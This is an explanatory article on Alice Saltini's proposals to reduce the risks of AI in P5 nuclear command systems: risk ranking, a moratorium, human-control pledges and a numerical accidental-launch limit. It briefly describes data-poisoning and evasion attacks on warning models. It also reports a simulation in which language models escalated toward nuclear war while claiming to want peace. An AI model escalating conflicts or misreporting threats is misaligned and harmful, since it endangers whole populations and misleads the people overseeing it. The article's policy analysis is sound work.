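# Alice Saltini's proposals for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems among the P5 states

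## Who Alice Saltini is and how AI enters nuclear command

Alice Saltini is a policy researcher who studies what happens when states put artificial intelligence (AI) into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 includes the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders and carries out nuclear use. Since 2023 she has proposed ways to keep AI in these systems from causing a nuclear war by mistake. She addresses her proposals mainly to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (P5). These are also the only countries that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

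Saltini trained in Russian studies and nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. She worked at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies before she joined the European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European think tank. She was a research coordinator there in late 2023, then became a policy fellow, and had left by February 2025. She has also advised the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. As of September 2026, she was Senior Research Lead at the Rhode Island School of Design, a non-resident expert on AI at the James Martin Center and a research fellow at the University of Pisa, according to the ELN's *Alice Saltini*.

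Most of Saltini's proposals appear in four texts. In a July 2023 commentary for the ELN, she called for a moratorium, an agreed pause on putting the newest kind of AI into critical NC3 systems. Her longest work, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), followed in November with a method for ranking AI uses by risk and a wider set of measures. A year later, in the article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), she and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center proposed a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental launch. The latest text, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), is a policy brief that she first prepared for a European Union seminar.

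### From sensor to order

Suppose a missile leaves its silo. An infrared satellite detects the heat of its engine, and radars later detect the missile. Software processes both signals, and operators judge whether the launch is real and what kind of attack it might be. If they think it is real, they warn military commanders and the political leader, who consults advisers and chooses a response. The order then has to reach the crews who would carry it out.

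Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes the American nuclear command system in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The president works from the Nuclear Decision Handbook, a paper binder of reference material. Orders go out as Emergency Action Messages, by landline or radio.

AI could enter at each link of this chain. In early warning, it could compare a new signal with records of past launches and add intelligence about how ready the other side's forces are. For intelligence analysis, which starts before any launch, Saltini mentions software that looks for launch preparations in satellite images and, more speculatively, software that tracks submarines. In communications, AI could find a surviving route for an order after an attack has cut the usual ones, or help defend the network against intruders.

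Decision support is harder to place because the changes can come in small steps. Long imagines the binder on a tablet, then the tablet with links to databases, then a program that infers what the president is looking for, then one that recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. He thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. Uses of AI in targeting also vary in risk. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning to help with the first sorting of satellite images, and much American targeting, including nuclear targeting, starts from those images. Long sees little danger in that use, but he puts software that reassigns missiles to targets during an attack at the risky end of the range.

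Other uses are far removed from any launch decision. In August 2026 the US Air Force wanted a single AI interface for its Minuteman III missile maintenance data, which is now spread across dozens of separate systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*.

### Written rules and learned patterns

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used automation for the logistics of launch orders, for missile targeting and guidance, and for parts of early warning, where the aim was to give officials more time to think. These systems were rule-based, meaning that programmers specified in advance what the machine should do with a given input. Saltini notes that such systems work well when inputs are predictable and poorly when they are not. Both governments found that automated warning was prone to false alarms, and kept people in place to check it.

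The Soviet Union went further with Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a nuclear launch without any more action by the leadership once someone had activated it and certain conditions held. Long attributes this choice to Soviet politics, in which the leadership had no clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough to delegate the decision to them.

Deep learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Developers feed the examples through many layers of artificial neurons, and training adjusts the connections between them until the outputs fit the data. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are deep learning systems. They handle a wide range of tasks and improve with more data and computing power, which makes them attractive to armed forces. In her 2025 brief, Saltini asks for a "firm line" between the two kinds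 of AI, since decades of experience with the older kind is a poor guide to the risks of the newer one.

In practice, the line is getting harder to find. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as still semi-automated in November 2026, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. But the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Northrop Grumman, a weapons manufacturer, was already working in 2024 on machine-learning software to reduce the number of false missile tracks. Machine learning is therefore entering at the sensor end of the chain, in tools much narrower than a chatbot. In her 2023 report, Saltini writes that modernised NC3 systems may contain machine-learning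 algorithms "of unknown types". Outsiders know even less about the other four states, because most of the public literature concerns the United States.

### Four weaknesses and a problem of trust

Saltini's proposals rest on four weaknesses of current deep-learning models. She calls them unreliability, opacity, susceptibility to cyber threats and misalignment.

Unreliability mostly means hallucination, a false output that a system presents with confidence. For example, a chatbot makes up a historical event, or an image-recognition model reports an object that is not in the picture. A warning system could report a missile that does not exist, or classify a real missile as a meteor. Saltini stresses that a system can hallucinate without malfunctioning, because the models are statistical and the real world does not follow the smooth probability distributions they learn in training. Developers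 would also have to train nuclear warning systems largely on synthetic data, because there are hardly any real cases to learn from.

Analysts disagree about how much danger this adds. Long accepts that an AI system could raise a false alarm but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the semi-automated system already in use. Agahi points out that AI could also catch faulty sensors, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Long is surely right to compare AI with existing systems and their record. But he gives no error rate for either, and neither does Saltini, whose examples of hallucination come from chatbots and image recognition in general. It is not clear from the public evidence which system would raise fewer false alarms.

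Opacity is the "black box" problem. A large model contains billions or even trillions of adjusted numbers, and people cannot trace how it got from input to output. Researchers are trying to improve interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a system reached a result, but as of early 2025 Saltini saw a trade-off in which more transparent models performed worse. She thinks opacity matters less in a program that picks routes for messages than in one that advises a leader under attack, who has minutes to decide whether the advice is sound.

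Her July 2023 commentary is the most specific about cyber threats. In data poisoning, an adversary secretly alters the training data so that the model learns a wrong pattern. In an evasion attack, the adversary crafts an input that the unaltered model will misidentify. Either could make a detection system miss a real attack or report one that is not happening.

Misalignment means that a system's outputs depart from what its users want or value. The evidence for this risk is the weakest. Saltini cites a January 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models tended to escalate conflicts, and one produced the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world" for its move towards nuclear war. She adds in a note that the researchers tested the models without modifying them, and that training could probably remove the behaviour. She still worries about situations unlike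 anything in the training data, which would very likely include a nuclear crisis.

Even if the machine worked perfectly, people might misjudge how far to trust it. They may trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which Saltini calls a "trust gap". The July 2023 commentary opens with a fictional case of too much trust, set in 2029 during a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. An American detection system with a flawless record on test launches reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles. A human operator reviews the finding, but there is no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack against missiles that do not exist. Afterwards nobody can say for certain what caused the model's error. A person was involved throughout, and trusted the system because of its good record. Too little trust could also be dangerous,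 if operators hesitate over a true warning.

Keeping AI out of NC3 would not remove all of these risks. Leaders also rely on intelligence platforms and conventional military systems to understand a crisis, so errors or manipulated data in those systems can affect a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the result as false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Even without errors, AI in conventional weapons may lead a state to adopt a launch-on-warning policy if it helps an adversary find and destroy that state's nuclear forces. False alarms are most dangerous under this policy because the state would fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack.

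### The project behind the 2023 report

The November 2023 report came out of an ELN project on AI and strategic stability. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance paid for it. The ELN commissioned four studies, one each on what officials and experts in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom had written about military and nuclear AI. Saltini wrote the UK study, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). For the United States, she relied on open documents.

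The authors presented their findings at a first workshop. A second brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from the private sector, with experts from all five states. In its two tabletop exercises, players worked through a crisis in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its NC3 systems or was using AI-enhanced tools, to explore what would push them towards escalation or away from it.

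Saltini reports that AI contributed to information overload, and many players fell back on traditional systems for both data analysis and early warning. Players tended to accept AI recommendations that matched what they already believed, so a recommendation to escalate would appeal most to a leader already leaning towards escalation. Younger players seemed readier to trust AI outputs. Players often asked to understand the logic behind an output, and recognized that they might not learn whether a system had been reliable until the crisis was over. They also wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data sources.

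The report gives no statistics or number of participants, so these are an organiser's impressions, not measurements. This matters most for the remark about age, which would require counting the younger and older players and recording what each group did. The mix of trust and distrust is easier to believe, since the same person can ignore a machine on one question and defer to it on the next, depending on whether they like the answer. The request for independent warning is well founded even without numbers, because two systems that share a data source can share its errors.

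### What the five states want from AI

According to the country studies, officials or experts in all five states see uses for AI in early warning, surveillance and intelligence, decision support, targeting and secure communications. They broadly accept that a machine should not make the final decision, but they differ on what human control requires.

American interest centres on giving leaders more time to decide, transmitting orders faster and tracking enemy targets better. Some Russian analysts want AI throughout the command structure, but the Russian entries in the report's table of interests all come from experts, not officials. French official sources hardly discuss AI in the nuclear domain, and France worries more about other states relying on it too heavily. Chinese analysts consider AI too immature to support nuclear decisions. They also fear that an adversary's AI could threaten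 China's ability to strike back after an attack. From China's perspective, better American tracking of targets would be roughly that kind of threat.

Because the five watch one another in this way, they may not remain cautious. Some experts expect AI to enter NC3 more slowly than other military systems because the models are unpredictable. Saltini accepts this reasoning but thinks rivalry could override it, because each state fears that an adversary will gain an advantage first and may therefore adopt systems before anyone has verified that they are reliable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, from 2026, already describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. The pace of that race is hard to check because there is so little public information about China and Russia. Saltini and Pan expect the pressure to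 be greater on states that believe they are behind, which would be more willing to accept a risky system if it offered faster decisions or parity with a rival.

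## Ranking AI uses by risk and pausing the most dangerous

In her November 2023 report, Saltini proposes that the P5 agree on a way to rank uses of AI in NC3 by risk, and then pause the most dangerous ones. The ranking has two parts. Technological risk depends on the model, including how it works and how it tends to fail. Integration risk depends on the job the model does and how closely people supervise it. Saltini had the large models of 2023 in mind but wanted the framework to outlast them, so she based it on general properties that later designs would also have.

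| Part | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technological risk | Transparency | How far people can understand the way the model reached an output |
| | Generalisability | How well it adapts to different tasks and domains |
| | Performance | How well it does on benchmark tests |
| | Scalability | How much it improves with more data and computing power |
| | Reliability | Hallucinations, weakness against cyberattack, misalignment |
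| Integration risk: impact | Low | Monitoring system health, optimising communication paths, training |
| | Moderate | Sensor data analysis, cyber defence, logistics |
| | High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying prelaunch activities, identifying targets |
| | Very high | Autonomous retaliation |
| Integration risk: autonomy | Light | The system automates a single task |
| | Semi-autonomous | The system does part of the work, and people make the crucial decisions |
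| | Full | The system decides and acts without a person |

Saltini lists performance under risk. She reasons that models bring new dangers as they grow and improve, partly because people understand the more capable ones less well. But a model that is better at its job also makes fewer mistakes, and she does not settle whether a high benchmark score should raise or lower the risk rating.

### Two cases

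An AI model could pick routes for messages after an attack has destroyed part of the communications network. If it is a neural network whose choices nobody can explain, it would do badly on transparency. But its task is narrow, and operators can soon see whether a message has arrived. Saltini puts this use in the low-impact group, where she expects a glitch to do minimal harm. An assessor could probably let it run with little supervision.

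That rating depends on whether the old fixed routes still work when the model fails, which the framework does not cover. If they do, the worst result is a delay, but if the state has removed them, a failure during an attack could block an order to launch or to hold fire. An intruder who had tampered with the model might time the failure for that moment.

A vision model that searches satellite images for launch preparations, such as fuel trucks beside a silo, is also narrow. Saltini uses a similar case to show that specialised systems can carry high risk too. Her example is an opaque vision model that often hallucinates and is used to analyse satellite images. Such a system is semi-autonomous if analysts check every image it flags before anyone tells a commander, but closer to fully autonomous if its alerts go straight to the command post. A leader could then mistake a false alert for fact.

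The model's impact level is harder to determine. The framework rates analysis of sensor data, which includes satellite images, as moderate impact, but it rates identifying prelaunch activities as high. The model fits both descriptions, so a government that wanted to install it could choose the lower rating without breaking any rule. The correct rating might also change while the model stays the same, if analysts who used it to sort routine images began to rely on it for images of missile silos during a crisis.

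The framework has no weights or scores to settle such a dispute. It gives no rule for how much reliability would make up for opacity, or for whether an unreliable model in a moderate-impact use is worse than a reliable one in a high-impact use. It also counts autonomy twice at the very-high-impact level, because the only use at that level, autonomous retaliation, is fully autonomous by definition. Saltini calls the framework an initial concept and leaves the scoring system to later work.

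At a March 2024 panel in Vienna, some participants objected that a risk map is only a snapshot, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024). Saltini replied that states could apply her metrics to future systems as well as current ones. They could, but someone would have to repeat the assessment whenever a model or its use changed, and she does not say who or how often.

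### Counting and testing instead of scoring

A score may be the wrong goal. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, argues against putting such risks on a single scale. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes cost little.
- Companies are pursuing something similar in the commercial world.
- People have time to review the output.
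- They can check it against a clear ground truth.
- The rest of the system still works without the AI.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Lin thinks these conditions have no common unit, so policymakers should look at how many hold. But counting them is also a scale, one that weights every condition equally. The list still helps with both cases because it includes time and backups, which Saltini's 2023 factors don't. The route-picking model meets most of the conditions if the fixed routes remain. The image model does well in peacetime but worse in a crisis, when analysts have less time and leaders want to know what the other side intends, which photographs can't confirm.

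*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a June 2025 policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, focuses on how to gather evidence about risk. US defence and nuclear agencies would write a common standard for testing AI before it enters NC3. Testers would measure how often a model hallucinates under realistic conditions, using data similar to what it would handle in service, some of it secret. They would observe operators using the system while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system to see how it and its operators respond. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, would be in charge.

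These tests could supply numbers for Saltini's reliability row, and they treat the operator as part of the system, which her framework barely does. Testing would be a lot of work because American NC3 has more than 200 components by the memo's count. The memo also has no pass mark. Because the scheme is purely national, it would give Russia or China little reason to trust the results.

### Two versions of the moratorium

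Saltini called for a moratorium before she had a framework to support it. In the July 2023 commentary, she wanted all nine nuclear-armed states (the P5, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) to keep neural networks out of critical NC3 systems. Because some of them were reluctant even to discuss arms control, she asked that at least the P5 use the NPT meetings to begin talks.

In the November report, Saltini addresses only the P5 and covers a narrower range of technologies. She asks the five states to keep cutting-edge deep-learning models out of the NC3 functions where integrating AI is riskiest. She is particularly concerned with large language models and other foundation models, which developers train on huge datasets and then adapt to many tasks.

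The change matters most for small, specialised software. Northrop Grumman's tool for reducing false missile tracks would fall under the July pause if it uses a neural network and the system around it counts as critical, but probably not under the November pause. The November pause might also exclude the image-reading model, even though Saltini gives almost that exact case as an example of high risk, so the moratorium does not quite match her framework. Her executive summary uses the broader phrase "high-risk AI models", which could include the image-reading model, but only once states had a scoring system to identify such models.

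Either version would create a red line, a use of AI that states agree to rule out. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) assume that blanket prohibitions on capabilities are unlikely, because states want the strategic advantage. They suggest starting with an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, perhaps including any platform that can carry both conventional and nuclear arms. As far as they know, no such system is in operation yet, so governments would give up little. They also suggest rules for how AI-enabled forces behave near each other, modelled on the Soviet–American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989).

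A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would cover roughly the top impact level of Saltini's framework. It would be easier to negotiate than her moratorium, but it would not cover the warning software and decision aids that worry her most.

### The 1992 precedent

Saltini cites the American moratorium on nuclear test explosions, which began in 1992, as a precedent for a pause. By her account, the moratorium let the United States re-evaluate its practices and move towards computer simulations and subcritical tests, which involve no nuclear explosion. This made it easier for the country to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium continued.

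The comparison is weakest on detection. Seismic stations in other countries can record an underground nuclear explosion. Lin says much the same of older arms control, in which satellites could watch missile tests and the construction of silos. Satellites cannot see software, and even inspectors inside a command centre could not tell what a computer was doing without viewing the code running on it, which a determined state could disguise. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

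In 2023 Saltini argued that a pause would create space to discuss methods of verification. By December 2024 she had moved closer to Lin's position, writing with Pan that rigid rules would be "exceedingly difficult to verify with an intangible technology like AI".

A state could also abandon an AI pause faster than a test ban. Saltini's moratorium covers putting models into NC3, so laboratories could keep building and testing them elsewhere, and a government that wanted to end the pause would already have the software.

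Still, the United States stopped its own tests without waiting for a treaty, and that part of the precedent applies better to AI. Lin separates the danger of a rival's AI, such as software that finds one's submarines, from the danger of one's own. A state needs verification to be safe from its rival's systems, but if it keeps an unreliable model out of its own warning network, it avoids that model's false alarms whatever other states do. A moratorium therefore makes more sense as a restriction each of the five states adopts for itself than as an agreement that requires them to check each other's compliance.

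One objection to a pause is that states would give up a military advantage. Saltini replies that the rush for such advantages is itself a danger. That is a good reason for all five states to slow down together, but a weak reason for one government to wait if it suspects another of going ahead, unless it believes a premature system is also dangerous to the state that owns it.

### When the pause would end

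Saltini has worded the condition for ending the moratorium in several ways, three of them in the July commentary. Near the beginning, the pause lasts until the technology is "fully explainable" and its limitations have been solved. Later, it lasts until states have explored and reduced the risks and introduced formal regulations. In the last paragraph, either robust criteria for deployment or substantial improvements in interpretability and reliability would be enough.

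The November report sets the strictest condition for ending the pause, requiring that models be "entirely interpretable" and that the technological risks be solved. By the Vienna panel in March 2024, Saltini wanted the pause to last until states had agreed on a risk framework and rigorously evaluated it. The European Leadership Network describes this later condition in similar terms. Meeting the November condition would take a scientific advance that may never come, but governments could meet the later one by negotiating and testing, even if the models stayed opaque.

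In 2023 Saltini wrote that research on interpreting deep-learning models had "not yielded considerable results". In her February 2025 brief, she was more hopeful about mechanistic interpretability, a field that reverse-engineers networks to find the internal steps behind their outputs, even though it reduces performance. Lin sees a more basic limit, which is that machine learning finds correlations and cannot explain why it reached a conclusion without other techniques.

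As of late 2026, the November condition is still unmet. Researchers can say what many parts of a network respond to, but they are still far from being able to follow a large model from input to output. Leading models still state falsehoods with confidence, though some do so much more often than others. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for mistakes. But models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing their reasoning down, so this check may become less useful.

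Complete interpretability may be too much to ask. Engineers accept many components because they know the failure rates, and nobody can fully explain a human operator's judgement either. But there have been hardly any real attacks from which to establish a warning system's failure rate. A perfect record on test launches gave no protection in Saltini's fictional war of 2029.

### The cost of leaving AI out

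A pause would do harm if it kept out AI that improved warning systems. Marion Messmer, a security analyst writing for the think tank Chatham House, argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI could recognise patterns faster than people and so give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. She also warns about false positives.

Her example of a false positive is from September 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report an attack because he doubted that the United States would launch only five missiles and knew that the system was relatively untested. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

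Lin describes an American false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer. He thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Petrov judged correctly by considering things the sensors could not measure. If AI gives leaders a few more minutes, the benefit depends on whether anyone uses them for that kind of check.

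The narrower moratorium deals with this better. The November framework rates sensor data analysis as only a moderate risk, so states could add AI to early warning as an additional source alongside existing ones. The July version would keep neural networks out of any warning system considered critical, even networks that might detect a faulty sensor.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

In the February 2025 brief, Saltini recommends risk thresholds based on the principle that an AI failure must never lead to miscalculation or raise the risk of catastrophe. Assessors would consider the model's technical attributes, its role in NC3 or adjacent systems, the level of human control, and redundancy, meaning other systems that keep working when the AI fails. The 2023 framework did not include redundancy or adjacent systems among its factors.

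She applies the principle to a vision model much like the one in the 2023 report. Without verification and backup, a black-box model would be high-risk in early warning or intelligence collection. If developers could largely fix its hallucinations and security weaknesses, the same kind of model could be beneficial alongside other systems, even if it were not entirely interpretable.

States can apply the principle to the model that picks communication routes simply by keeping the old routes. Applying it to the image model is harder. The backup is often a human analyst, who may trust the model and pass its mistake on. A second model trained on the same images might make the same mistake. States can add more safeguards, but there will always be some chance that all of them fail at once, so states cannot guarantee "never" for any real system. Two months before the brief, Saltini and Pan had proposed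 a numerical limit on that chance.

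## Human control, the 2024 US–China statement and a numerical limit

Saltini and Pan meant their numerical limit to go beyond the promise several governments had already made to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, usually called keeping a "human in the loop". The US Department of Defense defined the phrase for weapons in general in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Its definition requires a person to select the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the machine can go ahead without approval. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition for their own nuclear weapons, and their promises cover different things.

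### The pledges before Lima

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the most detailed promise in a July 2022 working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On a plain reading, "informing" covers the people who interpret sensor data and brief the leader, as well as the leader. The Biden administration repeated the wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and applied it to decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom had already promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

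China and Russia had said much less. In her November 2023 report, Saltini found that Chinese officials stressed human control over weapons in general but did not specify AI's role in nuclear ones. Chinese scholars and some military officers seemed to agree informally that people would keep the final say. Russia was even less transparent. Its experts thought human judgement should be central to a nuclear decision, but the nature and extent of that control were still debated.

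Even the states that supported the wording struggled to get others to endorse it. The United States included human control of nuclear use in its February 2023 political declaration on military AI, then removed it that November. US officials told Saltini in confidence that this was to win more endorsements. Some of the countries whose endorsement they sought belonged to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and feared that any language on nuclear use would make such use look legitimate. The 2022 wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a summit on military AI in Seoul. China took part in the summit but did not sign the document.

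### One sentence from Lima

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the American readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully. China's official summary made the same point about human control. The two governments published separate summaries instead of signing a joint text, and neither explained what human control would involve.

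The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters in a case like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted his warning system in 1983. Petrov had no authority to launch, but he had to judge whether to pass on a warning, which is part of "informing" a decision. A state could give his job to an AI system and still keep the Lima promise, as long as a leader made the final choice. China accepted the narrower wording shortly after declining to sign the broader one, so the scope may have mattered to Beijing, although it could have objected to other parts of the Blueprint.

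### Saltini's assessment

Saltini and Pan wrote three weeks after the meeting that it was "too early to take a victory lap", because preventing an AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little about more realistic paths to an unintended launch. They still saw the statement as a starting point and wanted Washington and Beijing to build on it with measurable safety goals. In her February 2025 brief, Saltini again called commitments to human oversight insufficient on their own.

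One of her objections is that the promise did not cover all five states. This is now partly out of date. Russia had made no comparable statement by early 2025, but it affirmed a decisive human role in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association counted all five as having affirmed the principle in some form.

| State | Main statements | What people are to control |
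|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 working paper; Lima 2024; 2026 NPT report | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 2022 AI strategy and working paper | The weapons, politically, at all times; all critical actions that inform or carry out a decision |
| France | 2022 working paper, noted again in its 2026 NPT report | All critical actions that inform or carry out a decision |
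| China | Lima 2024; November 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons; all relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| Russia | 2026 NPT report | A "decisive role" for human judgement, with strict oversight by the top leadership |

Her second objection, that nobody can check these promises, still stands. A rival cannot see whether a person in a command centre is weighing the evidence or just following the system's recommendation. National law helps a little by giving officials a rule to follow. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Beijing, however, has no way to confirm that American officials follow this policy.

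The third and most serious objection is that a leader can be fully in control and still act on a false warning. Saltini cites press reports that the people approving targets chosen by Lavender, an Israeli AI system for identifying suspected Hamas operatives, acted as a "rubber stamp". Lavender is used for conventional targeting, which is a different kind of decision, but the reports show how little a formal approval step may involve. With only minutes to decide, a president would have even less chance to question an AI system's findings.

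### What the statement is good for

The case for the Lima sentence is stronger than the article suggests. The sentence is simple enough for two rival governments to agree on without defining AI or revealing anything about their command systems. It also clearly rules out a fully automated successor to the Soviet Perimetr system. Saltini puts autonomous retaliation at the top of her risk framework.

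The 2024 US–China statement was the first official text in which China said how human control applied to AI and nuclear weapons. A year later the UN General Assembly cited the statement and urged other states to make similar ones. Russia made one in 2026, though nothing in the public record shows that the US–China statement prompted it. The Trump administration maintained the American commitment, promising in its 2026 NPT report to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

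The sentence reduces one danger but leaves the danger from false warnings roughly unchanged, so that objection still stands. This is a good reason to look for a second measure, but not to dismiss the sentence.

### From fixed rules to measured results

Saltini and Pan modeled a second measure on the regulation of American nuclear power plants. Early regulators relied on prescriptive rules, which specify how safety must be achieved. They required several backup systems against foreseeable accidents, without estimating how likely each accident was.

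The 1975 Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did more research on the method after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 1986 it had a measurable benchmark that reactor accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once per million years of reactor operation. In 1995 the Commission issued a policy statement on wider use of the method.

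The industry pushed for performance-based rules, which set the result and leave the means open. In the commission's example, the regulator requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, and the skydiver can use a rip-cord or an automatic device. This approach became more useful as companies designed new kinds of reactors, for which many of the old required features made no sense.

Saltini and Pan argue that a list of required safeguards for AI in nuclear command would soon be out of date, because the five states will probably use AI in different ways and the models will keep changing. They propose a general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, along with a measurable target, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

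A country can meet the goal and still exceed the limit. Suppose its existing system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, and AI cuts that to 1 in 20,000. This meets the goal, but the risk is still 500 times the limit. Saltini and Pan want the limit to apply to the whole system, including the non-AI parts, so this country would have to fix its older equipment too. That seems right, since a false alarm from an old computer is just as dangerous. A state could therefore exceed the limit before installing any AI.

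The article does not specify whether the limit applies to each country or to the whole world, though its conclusion suggests a separate limit for each country. If five states were each exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be 1 in 2 million per year, or about 1 in 20,000 over a century.

### Working through an event tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Saltini and Pan start theirs with an AI system that hallucinates a threat. Other systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may check the original data from the early-warning system. If both safeguards fail, the false data moves up the chain and someone prepares strike recommendations from it.

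The article gives no probabilities, so these numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The AI produces 0.05 false warnings per year, or one every 20 years. The leader and advisers may reject the warning, which is a third safeguard added for the example. In the first case, each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. In the second case, automation bias makes the operators' check fail 1 time in 10.

| Step (invented numbers) | First case | With automation bias |
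|---|---|---|
| False AI warnings per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other systems fail to correct the data | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators fail to catch the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Leader and advisers fail to reject the warning | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accidental launches per year | 5 in 100 million | 50 in 100 million |
| Compared with the limit of 10 in 100 million | Half the limit | Five times the limit |

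The result in the first case is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00000005. Both cases have a human in the loop, and a state could truthfully make the Lima promise in either. Only the calculation shows which of the two systems meets the limit.

The state with the second system could fix it by getting false warnings below one per century, training its operators to catch more errors, improving the automatic correction until it failed less than 1 time in 500, or taking the AI out of early warning altogether. Even the first system might not pass, because Saltini and Pan apply the limit to all the events that could start an accident together, and this one already uses up half of it. Cyberattacks and faulty sensors would need their own trees.

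### Can anyone calculate the risk?

Multiplying the three failure rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which they may not. The players in Saltini's tabletop exercises asked for warning systems with separate data sources for this reason. The 1979 training tape that set off an American false alarm shows how one bad input can mislead every later stage that relies on it.

If a shared fault defeated all three safeguards at once in 1 false warning out of 1,000, the same invented rate of 0.05 false warnings per year would give an accidental launch risk of 1 in 20,000 per year from shared faults alone, 500 times the limit. To stay within the limit, shared faults would have to defeat the safeguards in fewer than 1 in 500,000 false warnings. Reactor engineers also estimate shared failures, but they have records from many similar plants, whereas nuclear command systems are few, secret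 and different from one another.

Human error is just as hard to quantify. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak on human and organisational factors, and in the example above a change in the operators' behaviour moved the result from half the limit to five times the limit. Drills could help. If operators caught the error in all of about 300 realistic drills, this would show with 95% confidence that they miss it less than 1% of the time under those conditions. But operators in a drill do not fear an imminent missile strike, and their failure rate in real nuclear crises cannot be measured this way.

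The historical record cannot show that a state meets the proposed limit either. There has been no accidental nuclear launch in some 80 years. If such launches happen at random at a steady rate *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). At a rate of 1 in 27 per year, that chance is about 5% over 80 years, so the record rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1 in 27. A state would need about 30 million years without an accident to show in this way that it meets the limit. Most of the existing record also comes from systems without deep learning.

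An event tree is meant to avoid this problem by building the estimate from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. This can work for some parts of the system, such as how often sensors report things that aren't there. For the rest, analysts would have to rely on judgement, and a government that wanted a particular system could choose assumptions that let it pass. Saltini and Pan criticise fixed rules as hard to verify, but other governments would also find it hard to detect such choices, because checking a rival's risk estimate would require its system designs and failure data, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

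The authors concede that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That follows if the calculation produces a frighteningly high number, but not if it produces no reliable number, because then the numerical limit fails too and simple rules start to look better. Reactor regulators have kept some prescriptive rules where they cannot define an objective measure, and they still require layers of backup. The reactor precedent therefore supports using a numerical limit alongside fixed rules, but gives little support for replacing them.

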